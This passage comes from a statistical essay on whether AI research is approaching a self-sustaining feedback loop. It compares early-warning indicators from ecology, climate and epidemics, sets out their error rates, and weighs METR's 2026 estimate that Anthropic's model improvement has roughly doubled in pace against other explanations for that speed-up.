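The comparison was somewhat uneven because the simulated diseases took 450 years or more to approach elimination but only 10 or 30 years to approach emergence. In the 30-year case, people stayed infectious for ten years on average, so R rose from 0.4 to 1 in about three generations, which left little chance for any indicator to detect the change. But speed doesn't fully explain the difference. When O'Regan and Drake made one of the diseases approach elimination in about 28 years, the autocorrelation still gave a clear warning, although the variance did not.

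Brett and colleagues point out that before a disease emerges, usually only a few people are infected, and often none, and the one-line model describes such small numbers badly. This would be less of a problem for a large laboratory, because its staff supply ideas steadily.

Slow recovery would be hard to detect if the loop approached the threshold quickly. In simulations by Brett and colleagues, people were infectious for a week on average and R rose steadily from 0 to 2. Most indicators gave a clear signal when this rise took 20 years or longer. At 20 years, R reached 1 after about 520 generations, which would take 260 years in an AI loop with six-month generations. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* also reports slowing before a measles-like disease returned in simulations, but vaccination fell over 15 years, which is hundreds of generations of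 measles.

The same team tested an alternative that copes better with rapid change. It fits two models to the record, one in which R is constant and one in which R rises steadily, and reports a rise if the second fits much better. When R went from 0 to 2 in 20 years or less and the window covered at least 200 weeks, this method detected the rise before R crossed the threshold more than 75 per cent of the time. However, the researchers gave it the true rates of recovery and of infections arriving from outside. An observer of a laboratory knows neither of the corresponding numbers, and the outside input is growing.

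High autocorrelation also can't show which side of the threshold a system is on. In the simulated epidemics it peaked near R = 1, so a value slightly below the peak could mean that a loop is approaching the threshold or has already passed it. The absence of a large outbreak doesn't show that R is below 1 either. In one of O'Regan and Drake's models, outbreaks stayed small and sporadic for at least ten years after R passed 1. Part of that delay came from waiting for an infected visitor to start a large outbreak. A laboratory would avoid that wait, but growth just above the threshold would still be slow.

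### Disturbing the loop on purpose

All of these tests infer the speed of recovery from shocks of unknown size. Scheffer and colleagues consider a deliberate disturbance the most direct test, because the experimenter knows when it happened and how large it was. The disturbance can be small enough not to push the system over the threshold. Experiments with lasers and neurons have confirmed that recovery slows near a threshold, but deliberately disturbing most lakes or climates is impractical.

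A laboratory could withdraw AI help from its researchers for a period, or give them more of it, and then time how long its accumulated progress takes to return to the level it would otherwise have reached. This time depends on R. Researchers' daily output is a poor measure because it may recover within days of the tools' return, whatever R is.

The table shows what share of a one-off lead or lag remains, according to Burtsev's equation with a half-year delay and vσ set to 1 per year.

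| R | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 61% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 61% | 66% | 63% | 57% |
| 1.1 | 61% | 70% | 74% | 90% |

The result is the same in every row for the first six months, because the disturbance has not yet affected the next round of research. A laboratory that stopped measuring then would learn nothing about R. Even at R = 1.1 the gap shrinks at first, which an observer could easily mistake for recovery.

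After two years, the share of the original gap that remains differs by 10 percentage points between R = 0.8 and R = 0.95. Suppose AI has doubled a laboratory's pace, and the laboratory withdraws the AI for three months, losing a month and a half of progress. To tell the two values of R apart with the usual error rates, the laboratory would have to measure the remaining gap to within about two days of progress. No current measure of AI capability is nearly that precise. A longer withdrawal would create a larger gap, but a company racing its competitors is unlikely to agree to one.

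Giving researchers extra AI help would sacrifice less progress. In the linear model, the resulting lead is as informative as a lag, but it may be tiny if the extra AI researchers have no spare chips for their experiments.

Disturbing a single team would disrupt even less work, and the other teams could serve as a comparison. But the team could catch up by adopting improvements from the rest of the company, which would make its recovery look fast even if the company's loop as a whole was close to the threshold. If the company disturbs all its teams at once, it has no comparison group and must rely on a forecast of what it would have achieved without the disturbance.

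Passive monitoring avoids these costs and can use existing records, but it needs far more data and assumes that the shocks stay about the same size. Deliberate disturbances don't require that assumption, so a few large ones would probably be more informative than years of passive monitoring, if anyone were willing to pay for them.

No laboratory or outside group appears to have published either kind of test on AI research data. Burtsev expects changes in how strongly gains reproduce may become detectable before the most visible acceleration, but he has no direct estimates of gain, closure or hardening. The recovery times in this section therefore depend on an assumed value of vσ and would be shorter if the true value were higher.

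It would be much easier to start with self-improving programs, whose runs take only hours or weeks. An experimenter could copy a program mid-run, undo its latest improvement in one copy, let both copies continue with equal budgets, and measure how quickly the gap in their performance closes, if it does. Repeating this at several points in the run would show whether the gap closes more slowly as the program gets better at improving itself.

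## How often early warning indicators give false alarms or miss

Researchers have tried early warning indicators on animal populations, lakes, climate records, brains and markets. An indicator needs both high power and a low false alarm rate. If it signals in 80 per cent of systems nearing a threshold and 80 per cent of stable ones, an alarm doesn't help an observer judge which kind of system they are looking at.

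### Short records

*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) measured the rates of false alarms and missed transitions for three records, which came from a simulated population in an increasingly toxic environment, laboratory water fleas that experimenters were pushing towards a crash, and Antarctic ice laid down before the end of an ice age.

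They fitted two models to each record. In one, the pull back to the usual state stays constant, and in the other it weakens steadily until the system collapses. They simulated 500 records from each model and checked how well a rising trend in variance separated the two sets. They also tried a likelihood test, which fits both models to a record and measures how much better the weakening model explains it.

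| Record | Observations | Crashes detected by variance, at 5% false alarms | Crashes detected by likelihood test, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, if it detects 90% of crashes | False alarms from likelihood test, if it detects 90% of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Antarctic ice | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

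For the water fleas and the ice, variance did no better than chance. Strong trends were common even in stable systems. In one simulated stable population, the autocorrelation rose with a Kendall's tau of 0.7, which looks like a clear warning.

The likelihood test did much better, but the simulated records came from the same models it fits, so these are best-case results. The perfect score for the ice also depends on interpolated data. Boettiger and Hastings warn that interpolation makes neighbouring values artificially similar, which can look like slow recovery. An observer who interpolated an AI laboratory's capability between model releases would create the same problem.

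Real populations also tend to fluctuate more than simulated ones, and their good and bad years tend to come in runs. In 2012 Perretti and Munch added this kind of noise to a fishery model and found that the usual indicators performed poorly. Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*, used the same model with three types of noise at three strengths. The standard deviation, which had performed best in the earlier study, was unreliable. Autocorrelation worked, but only after they removed the seasonal cycle.

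Heßler and Kamps had more success by directly estimating how strongly the system returns to its usual state. This estimate approached zero around the time the shift became unavoidable, even with strong noise. However, they used windows of 750 observations, and a laboratory measuring its progress weekly would need 14 years to fill one.

### Records chosen because they collapsed

Many early tests of these indicators used records of systems that had already collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that selecting records this way produces false alarms. They simulated populations that normally return to a healthy size but die out if they fall below a critical number. Conditions never changed, so no threshold was approaching, but 266 of the populations eventually collapsed by chance.

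Rising trends in variance and autocorrelation were more common in the periods before a collapse than in an unselected sample from the same simulations. To collapse by chance, a population has to suffer several losses in quick succession. These losses make neighbouring values similar and increase the variance, just as slow recovery would.

The one-line model from the previous section shows how large this effect can be. Suppose ρ is 0.5, so half of any deviation disappears at each step on average, and an analyst picks out a moment when the deviation happens to reach 4 units. The expected deviations in the three steps before it are 0.5, 1 and 2. The deviation seems to double at every step, although the system has not changed.

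The name "prosecutor's fallacy" comes from mistakes like one in a Californian trial. The prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower court took this as proof of guilt. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. Similarly, a stable population rarely collapses by chance, but a collection of known collapses may include many that happened by chance.

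The likelihood test found no weakening pull in any of the 266 collapses, but Boettiger and Hastings don't consider it immune to the error. They see repeated experiments as the real solution, because the experimenter can count every run, including the ones where nothing happened. An observer of AI research could make the same mistake by studying only laboratories that had suddenly sped up. Those laboratories' earlier records would probably show warning signs even if each had just had a run of good ideas.

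### Field records

In *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016) tested the indicators on 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea. They included records whether or not a dramatic change had occurred. The records covered 55 kinds of organism and lasted 39 years on average.

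They defined a turning point as a statistically significant change from one trend (rising, falling or flat) to another. A warning counted as correct if a turning point followed within ten years. The table converts their published shares into case counts.

| Indicator | Turning points with a warning | Turning points without one | Warnings without a turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 16 | 64 | 90 |
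| Autocorrelation | 19 | 61 | 72 |

Variance missed 80 per cent of turning points, and autocorrelation missed 76 per cent. Most warnings were also false. The false alarm rate is a separate measure, calculated only from records without a turning point. Variance rose significantly at some stage in 53 of these 91 records (58 per cent), and autocorrelation did so in 43 (47 per cent). Some of these rises came near the end of a record, so a turning point may have followed after the record ended.

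Burthe and colleagues also tested whether warnings and turning points were linked in time. They found a significant link in 2 of the 35 records that had turning points, about as many as chance would produce.

A defender of the indicators could object that many of these turning points were not the kind of threshold the theory describes. For example, a fish population that stops growing and levels off has a turning point under this definition. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) used a much stricter definition in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They looked for a sudden change in the amount of plankton over time, a matching jump when they plotted it against temperature and nutrients, and evidence of two states that could exist under the same conditions.

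Only four groups of plankton in nine lakes met this definition, and several well-known sudden changes did not. O'Brien and colleagues had 44 series from plankton that had gone through a transition and 242 from plankton that had not. The 44 are far from independent, because many came from the same group in the same lake.

The test favoured the indicators because it used whichever of several ways of removing trends and seasons worked best for the lakes with transitions. Even so, most indicators did no better than chance. With yearly data, the standard method of moving a window along a single species' record gave the right answer only 29 per cent of the time. Methods that combined several species reached 71 per cent at best, with a 95 per cent interval of 47 to 87.

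The most consistent indicator was based on the combination of species that changed most smoothly over time. With monthly data, it detected 62 per cent of the lake series with transitions and gave false alarms in 51 per cent of those without. With yearly data, the figures were 70 and 48 per cent. This is better than guessing, but an observer would still get false alarms in about half of stable lakes.

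*Prolonged Instability Prior to a Regime Shift* examined algae preserved in the sediment of Foy Lake and found that variance rose in some species before an abrupt change but moved at random in most. Nobody could have known beforehand which species would give a warning. Combining species avoids having to choose which one to watch. An observer of AI faces the same difficulty in choosing among many benchmarks.

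### Bee hives

The lakes in O'Brien's study could collapse suddenly, whereas a research loop crosses R = 1 smoothly. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. In the models it analyses, a honey bee colony shrinks steadily as more foragers die, and its size reaches zero at a critical death rate. This is the same mathematical type of threshold as the one below which a disease can't sustain itself.

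In simulations, the indicators worked in principle. With frequent measurements, they gave a significant warning after about 1,600 days. But they gave no lasting warning in a one-year record, however often it was sampled.

They then analysed temperatures that sensors had recorded every 20 minutes in ten real hives in Italy. Mites infested five of the colonies, which eventually collapsed, and beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. The table shows how well the trend in each indicator separated the two groups (a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing).

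| Indicator | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The simple average did best, but its score could still be luck. If each hive counts once, a useless indicator would score at least 0.66 about one time in five.

Even the falling average would have been useless as an alarm. Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm level that best separated collapsing hives from healthy ones and required the trend to stay above it for at least five days. With daily averages, the alarm went off in three of the five collapsing hives and in all five healthy ones. With measurements every 20 minutes, it went off in all ten hives.

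The indicators may have failed for several reasons. Hive temperature is a poor measure of a colony's strength. It sometimes stayed steady while the colony shrank, and it fell in autumn even in healthy hives. The temperature fluctuations were already strongly correlated before the colonies were in trouble, so slower recovery was hard to notice. Deaths may also have increased too quickly for the fluctuations to adjust.

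Most of these problems would affect an AI laboratory too. Benchmark scores measure research productivity only indirectly, and the timing of new chips and models doesn't depend on R. A laboratory would also have far fewer observations than a hive with a sensor.

### Where the indicators have worked

The clearest successes come from experiments. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, ecologists gradually added large predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an untouched lake nearby. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web shifted. This shows that early warning indicators can work in a whole ecosystem, but two lakes are not enough to estimate an error rate.

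Laboratory populations have provided more repetitions. The water flea data that Boettiger and Hastings analysed came from an experiment that John Drake and Blaine Griffen published in 2010. Drake and Griffen compared populations in worsening conditions with others in constant conditions and found warning signs before the declining populations died out. In 2012, Lei Dai and colleagues found similar signs in yeast populations approaching collapse.

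The experimenters in these studies knew that a threshold existed, moved the system towards it slowly and measured often. They also had something to compare the results with, which was essential. Boettiger and Hastings deliberately chose a water flea population whose variance had risen, but they could not reliably tell an approaching crash from chance using a single record of that length.

Early warning indicators also appear to have worked in some historical records. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a lake whose sediment shows that it flickered between clear and murky conditions years before it became permanently murky. This is plausible evidence, but researchers studied the lake because it had changed, so it doesn't show how often lakes flicker without changing permanently.

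### Ice ages and the Atlantic

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, looked for warnings before the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, abrupt warmings during the last ice age that left traces in Greenland's ice. They chose these events because the climate had jumped repeatedly between the same two states, which made it likely that the jumps were real transitions. They calculated variance and autocorrelation in moving windows before each warming and found no significant warning before any of them. The number of events is given as 17 in the text and 25 in a figure caption.

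Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded that random fluctuations had probably pushed the climate from one state to the other without it first approaching a threshold, so the indicators would have had nothing to detect. The time between warmings also fitted a process in which a jump is equally likely at any moment.

They argue that a real approach to a threshold must raise both variance and autocorrelation. In the one-line model, if ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the variance stays constant only if the variance of the shocks happens to halve at the same time. Requiring both increases should therefore prevent some false alarms but cause more misses, because autocorrelation is hard to measure.

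Whether a warning appeared also depended on how the data were processed. In 2018 Niklas Boers looked only at the faster fluctuations in the same ice core and reported significantly more warnings than chance would produce. If he is right, the warmings were not purely random.

A similar dispute concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and returns cold water at depth. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the circulation would collapse by extrapolating warning signs in sea surface temperatures. Their estimate was around the middle of this century, with a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the extrapolation with different temperature records and different ways of estimating the circulation's strength. Their dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

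Extrapolation magnifies small errors. Suppose an observer estimates that a research loop's recovery rate has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40 per year over five years, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. At that pace, the rate would reach zero in another 20 years. But the 95 per cent range for the fall includes no fall at all, so the rate could reach zero in about eight years or never. The calculation also assumes that the decline is linear, which it may not be.

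Recent work hasn't settled the Atlantic dispute. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, conclude that the circulation is nearing its threshold. But *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds no sign of weakening in the historical record. In *Persistent memory and tail-risk amplification in Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation variability* (2026), climate models show no significant rise in a related indicator between 1850 and 2014. The paper calculates that a detectable rise would appear only in the last 10 to 35 years before the threshold, so the absence of one is weak evidence about the more distant future.

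*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), another theoretical paper, similarly shows that in systems with several interacting variables, the usual indicators may appear only very close to the threshold.

Analysts can also tune an indicator until it succeeds on past events. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that choosing the variable, filter and alarm level this way can give false results when the method is applied to a new event. One safeguard is to make forecasts that can be proved wrong. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, recommend giving every forecast a time limit. For example, "R will pass 1 within two years" is more useful than "the loop is approaching its threshold", which may never be proved wrong.

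### Seizures, crashes and epidemics

Many epileptic seizures have been recorded in detail, while comparable records of abrupt changes in lakes and climates are rare. In 2019 Theresa Wilkat and colleagues examined long brain recordings from 28 people with epilepsy. They compared the performance of variance and autocorrelation as indicators with chance, and found no evidence of slowing before 105 seizures. Seizures may have other warning signs that these indicators did not detect.

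In 2016, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported that variance rose strongly before major crashes of the past century in American and European stock indices, but autocorrelation did not. They concluded that the crashes came from increasingly large shocks, without a slowing of the market's recovery, and cautioned that rising variance may give false alarms. Ditlevsen and Johnsen's rule requires both variance and autocorrelation to rise, so it would have given no alarm before these crashes.

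The return of COVID-19 in Europe after the first wave is the closest of these cases to a research loop, because R rose through 1 from below. In 2022 Fabian Dablander and colleagues found that the indicators generally fell before the second wave, although in theory they should have risen. Case numbers were still settling after the first wave when conditions changed again, and this hid any slowing. A laboratory that releases several models a year may likewise never settle between releases.

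### Machine-learning classifiers

A neural network might recognise patterns that variance and autocorrelation do not capture. In 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained one on simulated records of systems approaching different kinds of threshold. It outperformed the standard indicators on other models and on some real records, including past climate records. However, the real records were mostly of known transitions, so they are better evidence of how often the network misses a transition than of how often it gives a false alarm.

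O'Brien and colleagues tested two versions of a different network, EWSNet, on their lake data. One was trained on simulated data in its original units and the other on data rescaled to a common range.

| Version of EWSNet | Data | Transitions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| Original units | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| Rescaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
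| Rescaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |

The version trained on original units gave an alarm for almost every lake series, and the rescaled version gave one for very few. Neither could reliably tell the two kinds of series apart. The 92 per cent figure alone would make the classifier look excellent.

The developers of EWSNet recommend training it further on data that resemble the target system. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately skipped this step to test EWSNet as a general tool. Further training might help with lakes, which researchers can simulate realistically. For AI research, nobody has a record of a confirmed crossing to train on, so developers would have to use simulated loops, and the classifier would learn whatever those simulations assumed about hardening, delays and outside input.

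### Error rates compared with a research loop

The table lists the error rates. For the population and ice records, Boettiger and Hastings fixed the false alarm rate at 5 per cent and measured the miss rate.

| Test | Length of record | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, variance | 40 observations | 5% | 75% |
| Simulated population, likelihood test | 40 observations | 5% | 39% |
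| Water fleas, variance | 16 observations | 5% | 95% |
| Water fleas, likelihood test | 16 observations | 5% | 66% |
| Antarctic ice, variance | 121 observations | 5% | 95% |
| Aquatic species, variance | 25 to 264 years | 58% of records | 80% |
| Aquatic species, autocorrelation | 25 to 264 years | 47% of records | 76% |
| Lakes, best combined indicator | 9 to 30 years, monthly | 51% | 38% |
| Lakes, EWSNet in original units | 9 to 30 years, monthly | 80% | 8% |
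| Bee hives, falling average temperature | One season, daily | 5 of 5 hives | 2 of 5 hives |
| Second COVID-19 wave, standard indicators | A few months, daily | Not measured | Most countries |

The water flea and simulated population records are the closest in length to a research loop's. A laboratory that releases a few models a year would take several years to collect even 16 observations. The likelihood test is clearly the better choice for records this short, but it still missed two-thirds of the crashes in the water flea case.

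The bee hives have the same kind of threshold as an AI research loop, but the colonies were declining towards it, and O'Regan and Drake's simulated epidemics suggest that a decline is easier to detect than a rise. The COVID-19 row matches a research loop in both its upward direction and its rapidly changing conditions, but it has the least encouraging result. The lake rows are less relevant because their sudden collapses have no equivalent at R = 1, though several influences change at once in lakes, as they do in a laboratory.

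A laboratory could estimate its own error rates with Boettiger and Hastings' method before relying on any indicator. It would simulate several hundred records as short and noisy as its own, half with R constant and half with R rising towards 1. Every simulated record would need to include the laboratory's actual growth in staff and chips. If the indicator rose about as often in both halves, a rise in the real record would not be evidence that R was approaching 1.

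## Testing capability curves for acceleration

Early warning indicators are meant to detect a threshold from small fluctuations around a trend. An observer can also test the trend itself for acceleration, because a self-sustaining loop should make capabilities grow increasingly fast. Outsiders can do this with published benchmark scores.

On a capability index such as the ECI, each doubling of efficiency or training compute adds about the same number of points, so a straight line means exponential growth. Acceleration means gaining more points per year than before.

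### A single change of slope

The simplest test fits a line whose slope can change once, at a date D:

score = a + b × t + c × (years since D) + noise

The third term is zero before D, so the pace is b before that date and b + c after it. If the observer chose D in advance, a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate detects acceleration when c is at least 1.645 times its standard error.

But observers usually choose the date after seeing the scores, by trying many dates and keeping the one with the largest change. This often produces an apparent turning point even when the pace is steady. If the errors in the scores are independent, searching the middle 70 per cent of a long record raises the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 17 per cent. This follows from the statistician Robert Davies's formula for the largest of many related test statistics. Requiring a change of about 2.25 standard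 errors brings the rate back to 5 per cent.

The size of the change also depends on the date chosen for the break. In April 2026 Anthropic looked for a break in the AECI, its own version of the ECI. When it placed the break at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the break to the release of Opus 4.6, less than three months later, gave a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but this new pace depended almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview.

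### Steady or still rising

A loop with R at 0.5 can also change the slope, so the observer needs to know whether the pace keeps rising afterwards. The test compares a straight line on the index with a curve that bends upwards, which would mean faster-than-exponential growth.

A short record of capability scores rarely shows whether progress is steady or accelerating. Suppose a laboratory gains 30 points in a year, either at a steady pace or at a pace that doubles from 20 points a year to 40. The best-fitting straight line stays within 1.7 points of the accelerating curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If that is a 95 per cent interval and the errors are independent, it would take about 34 models from that year to detect the acceleration with a 5 per cent false alarm rate and 80 per cent power. If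 the pace kept rising at the same rate through a second year, a handful of models would be enough.

A bend in a capability curve can also come from the scale used to measure capability. METR's time horizon measures how long a person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would seem to improve faster as they passed through that range.

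The ECI's scale has a similar weakness. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares the scale to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not represent the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Benchmark designers also respond to what current models can do. Two indices that accelerate together may therefore share a measurement error, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent confirmation.

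### A test for explosive growth

Economists looking for price bubbles use a test that Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published in 2015. It begins with a regression much like the one-line model of slow recovery:

next change = a + δ × current level + noise

If δ is negative, the series tends to return to its usual level. If δ is zero, it wanders with no tendency to return, which statisticians call a unit root. If δ is positive, deviations compound. When the series is a laboratory's lead over its expected path, measured once per generation, 1 + δ equals R. This test is called "right-tailed" because it checks for a positive δ, whereas most unit-root tests check for a negative one.

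If the test is run once on 25 observations, raising the alarm whenever the estimate of δ is above zero gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent when the true value is zero. But a bubble can start and burst in the middle of a record, so Phillips, Shi and Yu run the regression on every window above a minimum length and keep the largest test statistic. With 100 observations, this raises the threshold for the test statistic from about 0 to about 2. In a record of 16 models, their rule for the minimum length would allow windows as short as seven models.

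These levels assume that the series has almost no trend, which is reasonable for share prices relative to dividends but not for a capability index. When a steady trend is much larger than the noise, the statistic from a single regression is as likely to be above zero as below it. The simple rule would therefore give a false alarm on such an index about half the time. Removing the trend first avoids these false alarms but may also remove the acceleration.

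The test also needs many generations. Suppose an observer knows a laboratory's expected path exactly and records its lead once per generation. At R = 1.1, ten generations of growth would add about 0.9 to a statistic that must exceed about 1.3, so the test would probably miss the crossing. Twenty generations would add about 3. At R = 1.5, five generations would add nearly as much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

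The most thorough test of a real laboratory is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), describes how METR carried it out. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

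METR was able to include models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR dated these models by when they became available to most employees. Using public release dates can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. If a company cuts the delay before release from six months to two over a year, twelve months of progress reaches the public in eight, and the pace appears to be 1.5 times what it was.

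In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The lower end is far enough above 1 that searching the data for the date of the break can't explain the change. Anthropic had also found a factor of 1.86 in April, with a break at nearly the same time. The models it built after that provided new data to test the result, and their scores kept rising at the faster pace.

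The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which matter more. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Including the internal models makes that argument hard to sustain and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump and a smaller change of slope can occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's chart with both and found that the later pace was 1.63 times the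 earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available.

| Analysis | New pace divided by old pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 to 1.69 |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. A figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

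METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to calculate R. The slope of 1.9 is therefore much easier for outsiders to check than the 80 per cent estimate.

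### Other explanations for the doubling

An unusually large training run could also produce a jump that looks like acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Mythos appeared, Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Six months of progress at the old pace is worth about 8 points. At 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, a fivefold increase would be worth about 10 points, so a larger training run could explain the whole jump. Todd thought that either this or chance was a more likely explanation than a feedback loop.

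METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay points out that this might not rule out a jump, since Mythos Preview could have been on the same compute trend as Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came after it, were well below that trend. But a single large run can't easily explain why internal models continued to improve at the faster pace.

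Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them, at about the time the first reasoning models appeared. The best ECI score across all companies began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40 per cent faster that October. A new way of training could account for these accelerations. Reasoning models learn to work through problems step by step, using reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

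In a comment on METR's findings in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later.

I find no better rival to the feedback explanation in the public data.

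OpenAI's doubling happened before coding agents were much use in research, which shows that a laboratory's pace can double without much help from AI. METR's guess of 80 per cent is evidence on the other side. The two are partly compatible, because METR also thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025, when the break occurred. AI help might then have sustained a pace that a new training method started.

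Some critics doubt that benchmark gains carry over to research at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the tasks that models complete inside companies with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, a doubling on the AECI would overstate how much more the models contribute to the next round of research.

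### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind examined its own research a month before METR's report and reached a different result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. According to an October 2026 article in Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

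The pace of capability gains stayed steady while automation rose quickly. The News International reports that the share of code changes in which AI wrote about three-quarters or more of the code rose from 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September. About 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. So AI can write most of a laboratory's code without visibly changing the laboratory's capability curve, at least for some months.

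In late November, Google DeepMind's chief nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress. This need not contradict the report, because AI help can contribute to progress without making it faster than before, for instance by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The laboratory's pace may also have changed after October. Its four Gemini 4 releases between 13 October and 18 November are weak evidence of that, since a company can split the same progress into more releases.

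### What a doubling shows

Even if AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, the loop could be well below the threshold. Steady feedback multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − R), so at R = 0.5 the pace doubles and then stays constant. METR's highest estimate, 2.9, requires an R of only 0.66. A supercritical loop would also double the pace before increasing it further, so a doubling alone doesn't show whether the loop is above the threshold.

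The doubling gives some evidence about each link in the loop, which Davidson (2026) assesses in *Updates from METR report*. Moderately better models seem to have added a lot of research labour, so Davidson now rates the link from models to labour as much stronger than before. The next link is from labour to total research effort. If extra labour were useless without extra experiments, Anthropic could not have doubled its pace while its computing power grew at the old rate. This counts against the most pessimistic views of computing bottlenecks, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson has become only slightly more optimistic about the last link, from research effort to better models.

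If AI did not cause the doubling, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, so anyone who doubts AI's role should change their mind more about the last link. Overall, Davidson considers the report to be evidence, though far from overwhelming evidence, for accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips.

### Cotra's inference from a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a more dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of capabilities progress, it must have made research labour about ten times as productive, and that the effect could compound.

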